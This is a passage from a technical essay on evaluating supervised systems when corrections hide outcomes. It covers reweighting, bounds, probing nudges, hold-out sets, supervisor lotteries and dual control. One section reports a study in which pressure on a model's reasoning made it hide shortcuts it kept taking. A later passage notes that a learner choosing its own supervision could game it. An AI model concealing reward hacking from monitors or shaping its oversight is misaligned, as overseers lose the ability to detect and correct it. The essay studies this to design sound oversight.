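Suppose the model flags 10% of all cases, unflagged cases fail 2% of the time, and nobody received treatment before deployment. Alerts now lead to treatment in 8% of all cases, lowering the risk in those cases by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 10%. This prevents failures in 0.3 × 0.08 = 2.4% of all cases. Adding those failures back raises the failure rate among flagged cases from the recorded 16% to 16% + 2.4%/0.1 = 40%. Sensitivity rises from 47% to 69%.

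Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% below its true value. The uncorrected failure rate among flagged patients was about 65% below its true value, so a true rate of 40% would have appeared as 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios, including one in which something else also began to affect treatment when the model was introduced.

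This is good evidence that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, but a simulation can't establish that they hold in a hospital. The method handles yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts. A doctor who relaxes because no alert has appeared would violate that assumption. The estimated effect of treatment also has to be right. If developers estimate it at 20 points in the example above when it is really 30, they will calculate a corrected failure rate of 32% among flagged cases.

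Ansari and colleagues show that this error shrinks when the model doesn't increase the total number of treatments. If intensive care is always full, for instance, a model can only change which patients get the beds, and errors in the estimated effect before and after deployment largely cancel. But they cancel only if they are the same size, which is doubtful if the model has changed what kind of patient receives treatment.

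### Bounds

When none of these assumptions seems safe, developers can calculate the range of answers consistent with the record. Manski, the economist who recounted Koopmans's thought experiment, did much to develop this approach. In the original example, untreated cases that failed make up 8% of all flagged cases. Treated cases make up 80%, and without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them might have failed if left alone. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

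| Added assumption | Failure rate without treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 88% |
| Treatment never causes a failure | 16% to 88% |
| Treated cases were at least as risky as untreated ones | 40% to 88% |
| Treatment prevents at most 80% of failures | 40% to 48% |

The lower end of the second row is the recorded rate, so a model retrained on outcomes alone gives the lowest risk possible if the treatment is harmless. The range in the third row is still very wide, but it justifies flagging these cases at a threshold of 15%. The range is only as trustworthy as its assumptions, and the third would be wrong if doctors withheld treatment from patients they considered beyond help.

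### Replaying a takeover

Weighting, treatment models and bounds give rates for groups of cases. But after a safety driver takes over from a driverless car, developers may want to know whether that particular takeover prevented a crash. They can replay the incident in a simulator.

In the lane example, with a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, suppose the car is 1 unit from the center and its software proposes no steering. The driver takes over and steers by −2, then by −0.3. The next two logged positions are 0.3 and 0.38.

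1. Recover the disturbances. The equation predicts 0.1 for the first position and 0.18 for the second, so a gust must have pushed the car by 0.2 each time.
2. Replace the driver's steering with what the software would have done. Suppose it would have continued not to steer.
3. Run the equation again with the same gusts. The car reaches 1.3 and then 1.63. If the lane ends at 1.5, the takeover kept the car in its lane.

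The replay is accurate only if the model of the world response is accurate. In the rival model from the same lane, with a = 0.6 and b = 0, steering has no effect. Whatever steering developers put into its replay, the car ends up at 0.3 and 0.38 again, so the takeover appears to have been unnecessary. If developers can't separate a from b using the record, they also can't use it to determine what the driver prevented.

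Replaying a drive on a real road also requires a model of how other people react. A cyclist who saw the car brake might have swerved if it hadn't, so replaying the cyclist's recorded path could produce a crash that would not have happened. Developers can check the simulator against logged drives in which nobody took over, but those drives contain few of the dangerous situations that matter most.

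### Corrections that change only the measurement

In the hospital examples, the record correctly shows that the patient's blood pressure stayed normal. Other corrections leave the behavior in place but make it harder to see, much as a drug that lowers a fever can hide an infection that is still spreading.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Developers read this text to check whether a model is cheating on its tasks, but such pressure can lead a model to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stops taking them.

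According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

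Mentions alone can't separate the two explanations, because

rate of mentioned shortcuts = rate of shortcuts × share mentioned

Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and mentions 90% of them, so developers see shortcuts on 18% of tasks. If the observed rate falls to 9%, the model may now take shortcuts on 10% of tasks and still mention 90% of them. It may also take them on 20% and mention 45%, or on 30% and mention 30%.

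Weighting and treatment models don't help here, because they require correctly measured outcomes. Developers need a second measurement that the correction didn't affect, such as a direct inspection of a random sample of solutions. If the inspection finds shortcuts in 20% of them, the share of shortcuts mentioned must have fallen to 45%. Developers also have to keep the inspection results out of the training signal, or the model may learn to produce shortcuts that the inspectors miss.

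## Designing corrections and tests that keep the data informative

Inspecting a random sample of solutions works because the training process doesn't influence which ones get inspected. Developers can randomize the corrections themselves in the same way, by varying the action, the strength of the correction, who makes it, or whether anyone makes it at all. They can also hold the learner or a set of cases fixed to make changes elsewhere visible.

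### Nudges that stay within limits

The easiest experiment on the world response is usually a probing signal, in which a device adds small random nudges to the steering and logs them while the supervisor keeps correcting as usual. The nudges make the vehicle less steady, and the smaller they are, the longer the log must be.

The experiment fails if the executed actions barely follow the nudges. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measure how closely they follow by taking the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix between actions and nudges, squaring it, and dividing by the variance of the nudges. Developers can estimate this number from the log, and a value near zero is a sign of a large error in the results.

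Purely random nudges take no account of where the vehicle already is. Several in the same direction could push it out of its lane. The method that Hu and colleagues propose chooses each nudge as the experiment runs, subject to two limits set by the user. One caps the nudge itself. The other caps the output perturbation, which is the difference between the measured output and what it would have been without any probing. At each step, the software

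1. updates its model from the latest input and output,
2. uses the model to predict how much earlier nudges will still affect the output, which gives the range of new nudges that keeps the perturbation within its limit, and
3. picks the nudge in that range that reduces the uncertainty of the estimates most.

The last step is quick to compute. The information gained is an upward-curving quadratic function of the nudge, so its maximum is always at one end of the range, and the software only has to compare the two ends.

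In the lane example with K = 1, suppose earlier nudges have left the vehicle 0.2 to the right of where it would otherwise be. The user allows a perturbation of up to 0.2 and nudges of up to 0.3, both in either direction. After the next step, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the perturbation will remain, and a nudge of d shifts the vehicle by 0.5d. The software can therefore nudge by at most 0.16 to the right, but by the full 0.3 to the left.

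Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting data identify the model as long as both ends of the range keep a real chance of being chosen. They also give a condition under which the software can always find a permitted nudge. In the lane example, any positive limit meets this condition because the effect of each nudge shrinks by itself. In one of their simulated systems, with nudges of up to 0.05, a limit above 0.26 was enough. If the user sets a tighter limit and no nudge is permitted, the software adds nothing until the earlier effects have faded.

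These methods don't guarantee that the first nudges stay within the limit, because the software calculates the permitted range from a model it is still learning. In simulations where the output was supposed to stay at 1, ordinary random nudges often moved it by more than 0.25. The designed nudges moved it much less, but they still exceeded a limit of 0.12 early on, before the estimates improved. A user who can't tolerate that needs a good initial model or a separate hard stop. The proofs also assume that the controller is linear and known, which isn't true of a human supervisor.

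The designed nudges depend on earlier measurements, and therefore on earlier disturbances. The identifiability proof allows this, but using the nudges as an instrumental variable could give a biased answer when gusts last for several steps. Hu and colleagues instead fit the noise and the world response together.

Careful design is not always worth the effort. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies how many samples it takes to pick the true system from a list of candidates. In one example, the candidates differ in a single coefficient and there is only one input. Random nudges there match the best possible design on a lower bound for the number of samples. If the system has nine more inputs that don't affect the uncertain coefficient, random nudges spread the same power over all ten, and the part of the information that comes from the input falls to a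 tenth. Someone who knows that only the steering is uncertain can avoid most of that loss by nudging only the steering.

Small perturbations can speed up estimation even when a system is identifiable without them. In one of the systems that Hu and colleagues simulated, the delay was long enough to make the system identifiable with no perturbation, but allowing a perturbation of just 0.02 made the estimates converge much faster.

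### Varying the correction and the person who makes it

If nobody can add nudges, developers can vary how strongly the supervisor corrects. They divide the driving into blocks, choose a gain for each block at random, and log it. Two different gains are enough to determine a and b in the lane example. Choosing at random keeps the gain from depending on the road surface or the weather. Developers might ask a human driver to correct at 20 centimeters from the center in some blocks and at 40 in others, but they still have to log the driver's actual steering.

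Gentler correction allows larger deviations, and lowering the gain from 1 to 0.6 increases the typical distance from the center by a third. A third gain tests the design. In the lane model, the share of a deviation that survives one step is a − bK, which changes linearly with the gain K. Gains of 1 and 0.6 give shares of 0.6 and 0.8, so a gain of 0.8 should give 0.7. A clearly different result means that the world is not linear or that something else changed between blocks.

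Varied conditions also help when the log doesn't contain the individual inputs. In *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems*, Rajendran, Reizinger and colleagues (2023) study stable linear systems driven by random inputs, where the experimenter knows only how variable each input was in each environment. They prove that the system is identifiable, apart from the order and scale of the inputs, if there are more environments than inputs and the environments differ enough.

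The environments vary enough exactly when a matrix built from the input variances has as many linearly independent columns as there are inputs. Each row represents one environment and lists one divided by the variance of each input, minus the same quantity in a baseline environment. For example, if two inputs both have variance 1 at baseline, doubling both variances in one environment and quadrupling both in another gives rows of (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.75, −0.75), which fail because the columns are equal. Doubling a different input's variance in each environment gives (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), which pass. Scaling all the variances by the same factor therefore fails, however many environments are added.

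A system can sometimes be recovered with fewer experiments than it has variables. *One Intervention per Component is Enough* (Salehkaleybar, 2026) studies linear systems observed only in snapshots taken after they have settled, as in large gene-perturbation experiments. Each intervention cuts off the influence of all other variables on one chosen variable. One intervention in each group of mutually influencing variables is enough to recover the whole system up to a common scale factor, so two interventions are enough for ten variables that form two such groups. The scale factor remains unknown because snapshots don't show how fast the system runs. The result requires that one group influence all the others, directly or indirectly. It also requires technical conditions that Salehkaleybar checks numerically but does not prove to be typical.

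Developers can also vary who does the correcting, which doesn't require anyone to leave a case uncorrected on purpose. Suppose a strict supervisor corrects 60% of cases and a lenient one corrects 30%, and each is randomly assigned 5,000 cases. If 22% of the strict supervisor's cases fail and 31% of the lenient one's do, then raising the correction rate by 30 percentage points lowered the failure rate by 9 points. Dividing 9 by 30 gives the estimated effect of a correction, a 30-percentage-point drop in the chance of failure, with a 95% interval of about ±5.4 points.

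This calculation uses the assignment as an instrument, so the supervisors must differ only in how often they correct, not in how well. It also assumes that the strict supervisor corrects every case that the lenient one would. The estimate then applies to the cases on which they disagree. With only two supervisors, a difference in skill could account for the whole result, so a larger pool is safer. It is easy to check for two problems. The instrument is too weak if the supervisors correct equally often, and people have probably been swapping shifts if the cases differed between supervisors before anyone had acted.

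### Leaving some cases uncorrected

None of these designs directly shows what would have happened to a typical case without the correction. Measuring that directly requires leaving some randomly chosen cases uncorrected.

Suppose a system flags 10,000 low-stakes cases, such as deliveries that may arrive late. Staff correct 98% of them and leave a random 2%, or 200 cases, uncorrected. If the true failure rate without correction is 40%, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.4 × 0.6/200) = 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±6.8 points. If corrections prevent three quarters of failures, leaving these 200 cases uncorrected causes about 60 more late deliveries (80 instead of 20).

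The interval widens quickly when developers estimate a separate rate for each type of case. In the table, all types are the same size and have a failure rate of 40%.

| Number of types | Uncorrected cases per type | 95% interval for each type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 2 | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 4 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 10 | 20 | ±21.5 points |

With ten types, the data for any one of them are compatible with failure rates from about 18% to 62%. Restoring a margin of ±6.8 points for every type would take 2,000 uncorrected cases and cause about 600 extra failures. The test would need fewer uncorrected cases and cause fewer failures if its designers decided beforehand which distinctions matter and withheld corrections more often for rare types, so that each had enough cases.

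The payments company Stripe has used such a design against card fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that Stripe could not observe whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so retraining on the remaining payments made later models worse. In his illustrative example, a model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so the model caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds were never flagged, so the model catches 89% of all fraud. The next model trains on the released payments with a weight of 20 each.

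Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. A risk team can then set a monthly budget for the fraud the company accepts for evaluation. The team has to log every payment's probability of release so that analysts can weight the outcomes. Very low release probabilities save money but make the estimate erratic.

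Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals commonly treat everyone above a fixed risk score, which rules out weighting unless someone deliberately adds randomness. Pausing the treatment would produce unbiased data, but the hospital would have to send home or reassign the team that provides it, whereas a randomized trial keeps that team working.

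Chen and colleagues also use data from treated patients to compare prediction models. They use the untreated group to estimate each patient's risk without treatment and the effect of treatment, then reweight the treated patients to resemble people who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. In their experiments, this picked the better of competing models more reliably than using the untreated group alone. Simply averaging a model's scores from the two groups can select the worse one. The reweighting depends on estimates that may be noisy, so it still requires a reasonable number of untreated cases.

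Medicine has a milder version that withholds the warning but keeps the treatment available. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested keeping a random set of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, develop the idea for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors treat the held-out patients using their own judgement, and developers fit the next version of the score using only those patients' data.

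The resulting score predicts risk under ordinary care, which differs from risk without treatment. Suppose 40% of a group would fail if untreated. If doctors without access to a score identify and treat 30% of those patients, and treatment prevents three quarters of those failures, the failure rate in the held-out set is 31%. Patients who received a score and went untreated cannot replace the held-out set, because they were not chosen at random.

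Choosing the size of the set means balancing the patients who go without a score against the accuracy of the score that everyone else receives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

cost = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Let n be the number of patients held out of N, k₁ the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient with a score fitted to the n held-out patients. Suppose N = 10,000, k₁ = 1 and k₂(n) = 0.5 + 20/n. The total cost is lowest, at 5,612, when about 630 patients are held out. It rises to 6,080 when either 200 or 2,000 are held out.

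They also compare holding patients out with never updating the score and with retraining it on treated patients. Under their assumptions, which include gradual changes in risk and a score whose usefulness depends on its accuracy, the avoidable cost of either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With well-chosen set sizes and update times, the cost of holding patients out grows only as N to the power 2/3, so it increases fourfold when the population becomes eight times as large.

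A withholding design fails if people find ways around it. Doctors who have learned which patients the score flags may start treating similar patients in the held-out set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning held-out patients to doctors who see only that group, where this is ethical. Comparing treatment rates in the held-out set over time would help show whether this is happening.

### Cases kept out of training

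If developers train on every uncorrected case, they have none left for testing the resulting model. They can keep a reserved set of cases that are never used in an update, but it has to come from the cases that were randomly left uncorrected. If they reserve ordinary logged cases instead, they will only learn how well the model predicts what happens while the supervisor is still correcting.

In lending, the difference can be large because banks never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data on 1,967 loans that the German lender Kreditech had granted without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans accepted in the normal way. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir, 2024) likewise used loans from a randomized trial as test data. Correcting the way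 lenders evaluate their models was much more promising than guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and adding them to the training data, which promised only modest gains.

Reserving half of the 200 uncorrected deliveries for evaluation would leave 100 for training and widen the evaluation's interval to ±9.6 points. The reserved set also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose among many versions of a model, because the winner will partly be the version that happened to suit those 100 cases. Scores that keep improving on the reserved set but not on new uncorrected cases are a sign that this has happened and that the set needs replacing.

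Repeated test cases can show whether the supervisor has changed only if the material stays the same. Developers record a frozen copy of the learner in a set of situations and mix these recordings into the supervisor's normal work every few months.

The most informative recordings are those where the supervisor takes over about half the time. With 100 such recordings, a fall in the takeover rate from 50% to 30% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test takes some of the supervisor's time but puts nobody at risk. It fails if the supervisor recognizes the recordings. Response times that drop sharply on repeated recordings, but not on new ones, would suggest recognition, which developers can make less likely by rotating through a larger collection.

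### Who sets the experiment

These designs experiment on the supervisor as well as on the patients, passengers or customers whose cases go uncorrected. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the patients whose doctors will not see a risk score.

| Selection | Advantage | Difficulty |
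|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without asking them | Unbiased data | Patients have no choice, and might reasonably expect a score |
| Random hospitals or regions | Everyone in one place receives the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Respects patients' choice | Volunteers may differ from everyone else |

Relying on volunteers can bias the estimate substantially. Suppose half of all patients have a failure rate of 50% and the other half 30%. If 10% of the riskier group volunteer and 30% of the safer group do, the volunteers' failure rate is 35%, while the true average is 40%. Weighting can correct for recorded differences between volunteers and other patients, but not for unrecorded ones. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a hold-out set without consent may be defensible if it poses no immediate serious risk and the patients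 are not in a vulnerable state. They add that consent doesn't excuse exposing people to serious harm, and that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system.

Supervisors are easier to ask for consent, because they can agree in advance to a program that includes planted cases and random assignments without knowing which cases are planted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention the more troubling option of giving held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, so that doctors can't tell them from other patients. This could protect the experiment from bias, but doctors who had not agreed to it could fairly call it deception.

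The people running the experiment should fix its design before it starts, and the learner should have no say in it. The plan should state which cases are eligible, the share to leave uncorrected, the largest nudge, the end date and the results that would stop the experiment early. The lottery should run on a system that the learner can't read or influence. If a learner could choose when to go uncorrected, it would control part of its own supervision. If it could choose which situations to show a supervisor, training it to reduce takeovers might teach it to pick moments when the supervisor was tired, and the data would then be weak evidence of the supervisor's standards.

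A learner can make bad choices even when its objective seems harmless. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model's predictions change outcomes, warns that when they do, a deployed model that maximizes accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care.

Adaptive methods have to stay within the same rules. The software that Hu and colleagues describe chooses its own nudges, but the user sets the limits and the nudges go to a machine. *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (Xie and Bemporad, 2025) describes an algorithm with more freedom, which picks each input where its current model is most uncertain or where it has little data. Limits on the output enter only as a penalty, so the algorithm may break them, and Xie and Bemporad acknowledge that choosing inputs from past outputs can bias the estimates. For processes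 too fast for such calculations, they propose running the algorithm on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the process, and saving the sequence of inputs for use on the real one. In a supervised system, this also lets people review the whole sequence before anyone applies it.

### When withholding is unsafe

A safety driver can't ignore one pedestrian in fifty to improve the data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend hold-out sets by arguing that the alternatives spread the harm of inaccurate scores over everybody, but they accept that this argument fails where leaving even one case without a score is unacceptable.

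Chislett and colleagues use two real models to show when a hold-out set is acceptable. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts emergency hospital admissions over the coming year. Family doctors consider its scores alongside much else they know about a patient, so withholding the score for some patients is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, for whom a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues would rule out a hold-out set for this model, with or without consent.

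Developers can use simulation instead of withholding corrections when they know the relevant physics from another source. They can remove the driver from a simulated car and let it crash repeatedly. But a simulator fitted only to supervised driving has the same gaps as that data, as does a replayed takeover, so developers also need measurements from a test track or a probing experiment. Even a simulator that matches reality in mild cases may be wrong about skids or how frightened pedestrians behave.

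In shadow testing, the new learner receives live data and proposes actions, but the existing system or a person keeps control. This exposes nobody to the learner's mistakes, and developers can see from the log where its proposals differ from what was done. Those are the steps they most want to understand, but the log contains only the results of the action actually taken. Shadow testing also can't show where the learner's own actions would have led, or how people would respond to them. Chislett and colleagues similarly point out that testing medical models on stored data doesn't show whether doctors will see the scores, act on them, and help patients by doing so.

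A supervisor can sometimes delay corrections instead of stopping them entirely. On an empty test track, a driver who usually steers back when the vehicle has drifted 20 centimeters can wait until it has drifted 40. This shows how the vehicle behaves between 20 and 40 centimeters while keeping a hard limit in place. For some actions, no safe test is informative enough, and developers then have to decide how much the missing knowledge is worth.

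### Matching the design to the failure

The table starts with better logging because it takes less effort than any experiment. Which repairs take more effort depends on the system. The third column gives the condition that most often determines whether each repair will work.

| What the record can't settle | Least costly repair | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, or what the supervisor knew | Log proposed and executed actions, who was watching, and what they could see | The relevant facts can be written down |
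| The effect of an action that always follows the state | Small nudges within output limits | The executed action follows the nudges |
| The effect of an action when corrections respond to unlogged disturbances | Random nudges, logged and used as an instrument | The nudges act only through the action |
| The effect of an action when nobody can add nudges | Correction strength drawn by lottery for each block | The world responds in the same way in every block |
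| Whether corrections help, when supervisors choose the riskiest cases | Random assignment of supervisors | Supervisors differ in how often they correct, not in how well |
| Whether the learner improved or the supervisor changed | Repeated test cases with a frozen learner | The supervisor doesn't recognize them |
| What corrections prevented, at low stakes | Random withholding from a small share of cases | Staff leave the chosen cases alone |
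| What corrections prevented, at high stakes | Simulation, with shadow testing to find disagreements | The simulator rests on measurements from outside the supervised record |
| Whether an updated model is better | A reserved set of randomly uncorrected cases | Developers don't keep selecting models on the same set |
| Whether a correction changed behavior or only its visibility | Direct inspection of a random sample | The results stay out of training |

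## Deciding how much performance to give up for information

Every experiment on a supervised system gives up some performance. Whether the information justifies the loss depends on how it will be used and for how long. In Feldbaum's theory of dual control, this tradeoff is part of choosing each action, because the same action causes the loss and yields the information.

### One step with an uncertain gain

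Suppose a learner wants to move a vehicle 1 unit to the right, and steering by u moves it by

y = b·u + e

The disturbance e has variance 1. The learner's estimate of the gain b is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25, so the true gain could easily be close to 0 or to 1. The expected squared miss is

(0.5u − 1)² + 0.25u² + 1

The first term is what the squared miss would be if the estimate were exact and there were no disturbance. The second comes from the uncertainty about b and grows with u, because steering multiplies any error in the gain. The third comes from the disturbance.

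A learner that uses certainty equivalence looks only at the first term and steers by 2. A cautious learner minimizes the whole expression. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, gives the general rule, which for this example is

u = (estimate × target)/(estimate² + variance) = 0.5/(0.25 + 0.25) = 1

The action also determines how much the learner finds out about b. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study the same one-line model. If the variance of b is P before the action, it is P/(1 + P·u²) afterwards.

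| Action | Expected squared miss | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 (caution) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 (certainty equivalence) | 2 | 0.125 |

On the first attempt, certainty equivalence does no better on average than leaving the wheel alone, but it halves the variance of the estimate of b, which makes later attempts more accurate. If the learner acts cautiously on its second attempt, the expected squared miss on that attempt is about 1.49 after a first action of 1, and 1.42 after a first action of 2. The larger action raises the expected squared miss by 0.5 on the first attempt and lowers it by about 0.07 on each later one, so it is worthwhile if the learner will use the estimate at least eight more times. The break-even point is probably somewhat higher in practice, because later attempts would also reveal something about b. If only one attempt remains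 after the first, the best first action is about 1.05, barely more than the cautious action of 1.

### Caution and probing

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if all the estimates were exact. The caution part comes from uncertainty that the action can't reduce but can make more harmful. The probing part comes from the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are due, weighted by roughly how much it would matter then. In their example, a larger first action increases the caution part and reduces the probing part.

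They tested this approach on a two-period problem in which a known push drives the state away from zero and the controller tries to bring it back. In one case, a first action of 2.53 minimized the deterministic part alone, and 1.33 minimized the sum of all three parts. They simulated each candidate 10,000 times and found that the best first action was 1.63, so the approximation had led to a slightly too cautious choice.

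Probing mattered most in a case where the estimated gain was zero. No action was expected to help under that estimate, so four controllers did nothing in the first period and learned nothing about the gain. Their average cost was 24.10. The controller that accounted for the value of information started with an action of 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60.

In the other six cases, the same controller did slightly worse than one that allowed for uncertainty but not for future learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon, which left only one later decision that could benefit from better estimates. The other controllers also learned about the gain by accident, because their ordinary actions were large enough to reveal it. Deliberate probing is most valuable when normal operation would reveal little and there is plenty of time to use the result.

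### When certainty equivalence is optimal

A controller has a dual effect if its actions can change both the state and the accuracy of later estimates. Suppose a vehicle's response to steering is known exactly and only its position is uncertain, because the sensor is noisy. Steering then shifts the true position and the estimate by the same amount, so the error doesn't change and there is no dual effect. There is a dual effect when the gain is unknown, as in the table above.

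A dual effect can also come from the sensor. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example where the response is known but the variance of the sensor noise is 1 + x² at position x. Moving from 0 to 2 raises the variance from 1 to 5 and reduces the information in one reading from about 0.55 nats to 0.17. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The controller therefore has a reason to stay where readings are more informative, even if its goal is elsewhere.

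In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse linked this property to certainty equivalence. As Corva recounts, their theorem states that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect, meaning that past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in the "only if" half of the proof. They constructed a system where certainty equivalence is optimal even though actions affect the error covariance, and they gave a weaker condition that is still sufficient. The absence of a dual effect still guarantees that certainty equivalence is optimal, but showing that actions affect what a learner will know is not enough to show that the learner should probe.

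Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen at a single step. If certainty equivalence minimizes the immediate cost, it remains the best choice as long as the expected future cost is the same for every action. They prove that, under mild conditions, this equality holds exactly when the future cost, as a function of the estimate and its variance, satisfies a heat equation.

For example, suppose the future cost will be b² whatever the learner does. If the learner's estimate of b is m, with variance P, the expected cost is m² + P. A more informative action lowers P, but it also makes the next estimate vary more, which raises the expected value of m² by the same amount. The expected cost doesn't change, because the learner can't use the information to choose a better action. This result covers one step at a time, so proving that certainty equivalence is optimal over a whole task would require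 the same check at every step.

### Why the exact optimum is rarely computable

In principle, dynamic programming finds the ideal balance between control and learning. It starts at the last step and works backward, using

best expected cost from a belief = minimum over actions of (expected cost now + best expected cost from the next belief)

A belief here consists of all the information the controller has, including how uncertain it is. At the last step, new information can't improve any later decision, so the cautious rule is optimal. At earlier steps, the controller has to average over every observation an action might produce and every later decision that might follow. Wang and colleagues note that this calculation generally has no closed-form solution, even for the one-line model above, where two numbers describe the belief.

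The lane example needs six numbers: the vehicle's position, the estimates of a and b, their two variances and their covariance. A grid with 100 values for each would contain a trillion points, and the software would have to minimize over actions at every point for every time step. A coarser grid would help, but each additional unknown parameter adds more dimensions.

Practical methods therefore use approximations. *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025) distinguishes between implicit and explicit methods. Implicit methods approximate the backward calculation, and probing results from that calculation. Explicit methods add a reward for information or a requirement to vary the input. They are simpler and can handle limits on the state more easily, but someone has to choose how strongly to encourage exploration.

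That choice can be delicate. One of the explicit methods that Ritschel describes puts a weight ρ on reducing uncertainty. In the one-step example, its rule is

u = 0.5/(0.25 − 0.25ρ)

With ρ = −1 the rule gives 1, the cautious action, and with ρ = 0 it gives 2, the same as certainty equivalence. It gives 2.5 at ρ = 0.2 and 20 at ρ = 0.9, and it is undefined at ρ = 1 because the denominator is zero.

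### When doubt stops a learner from acting

A cautious learner takes smaller actions when it is less certain, but smaller actions reveal less about the gain. In the table, the estimate stays at 0.5 and only its variance increases.

| Variance of b | Cautious action | Share of the variance that the next observation removes | The same share under certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
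| 1 | 0.4 | 14% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 5% | 94% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1% | 99% |

If the gain is constant, the variance can't rise, and the cautious learner improves slowly. But gains can change as tires wear or loads shift, and each change adds to the uncertainty. Under the cautious rule, one observation never removes more variance than the square of the estimated gain. If the estimate stays near 0.5, that limit is about 0.25, so if changes in the gain add 0.3 per step, the variance rises at every step and the learner gradually stops steering.

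Ritschel calls this the turn-off phenomenon and concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters. The phenomenon is most likely when the estimated gain or the control signal is small. Setting a minimum size for the action or an upper limit on the uncertainty keeps some information coming in, though neither remedy makes the learner weigh the value of information.

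Supervision could produce a similar spiral. A supervisor who is unsure about a learner may step in sooner, which leaves less evidence about what the learner would have done and gives the supervisor no reason to become more confident.

### Errors that don't affect control

Some unknowns are not worth probing. In the lane example, data from a fixed gain K determine only a − bK, but a learner that needs only the best gain may not need to know a and b separately. Liu's condition of controller identifiability makes this precise. Vignola and colleagues restate it as the requirement that every invisible error be harmless. An error is invisible if it doesn't change the data that the best controller generates, and harmless if acting on it doesn't raise the cost, at least to second order for small errors.

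Whether the lane example meets this condition depends on whether the objective penalizes steering. Suppose first that it doesn't, and the only aim is to keep the vehicle close to the center. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, the best gain is a/b = 2.2, which removes the whole expected deviation in one step. An invisible error multiplies a and b by the same factor, so it doesn't change this gain. For example, a learner whose model has a = 2.2 and b = 1 still chooses 2.2. The data would reveal an error in the ratio. If the learner's model implied a gain of 2, the learner would expect no deviation to remain, but the data would show that 10% did.

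Now suppose that squared steering is penalized as much as squared distance from the center. The best gain falls to 0.96, and some deviation should remain after each step. Different models can now recommend different gains, and each can correctly predict the result of the gain it recommends. For example, a learner whose model has a = 0.93 and b = 0.073 would treat steering as nearly useless and choose a gain of 0.4. It would expect 90% of each deviation to remain after a step, as it does on the real vehicle. The average penalty would be almost twice the minimum, but data collected only at that gain would not contradict the model.

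A harmless error can also become harmful if the objective changes. Suppose the learner with a = 2.2 and b = 1 has been driving without a steering cost, and its developers then add one. The learner now uses its model to calculate a gain of 1.84, but the best gain is 0.96, so the average cost is about 45% higher than necessary.

### How fast the cost of learning grows

Researchers measure the performance lost to learning as regret, the total shortfall compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. According to Vignola and colleagues, earlier work established that when nothing about a linear system is known in advance, the worst-case regret over T steps must grow roughly as √T. Certainty equivalence with added noise achieves that rate. Faster learning is possible when ordinary control already reveals what the learner needs, for instance because b is known.

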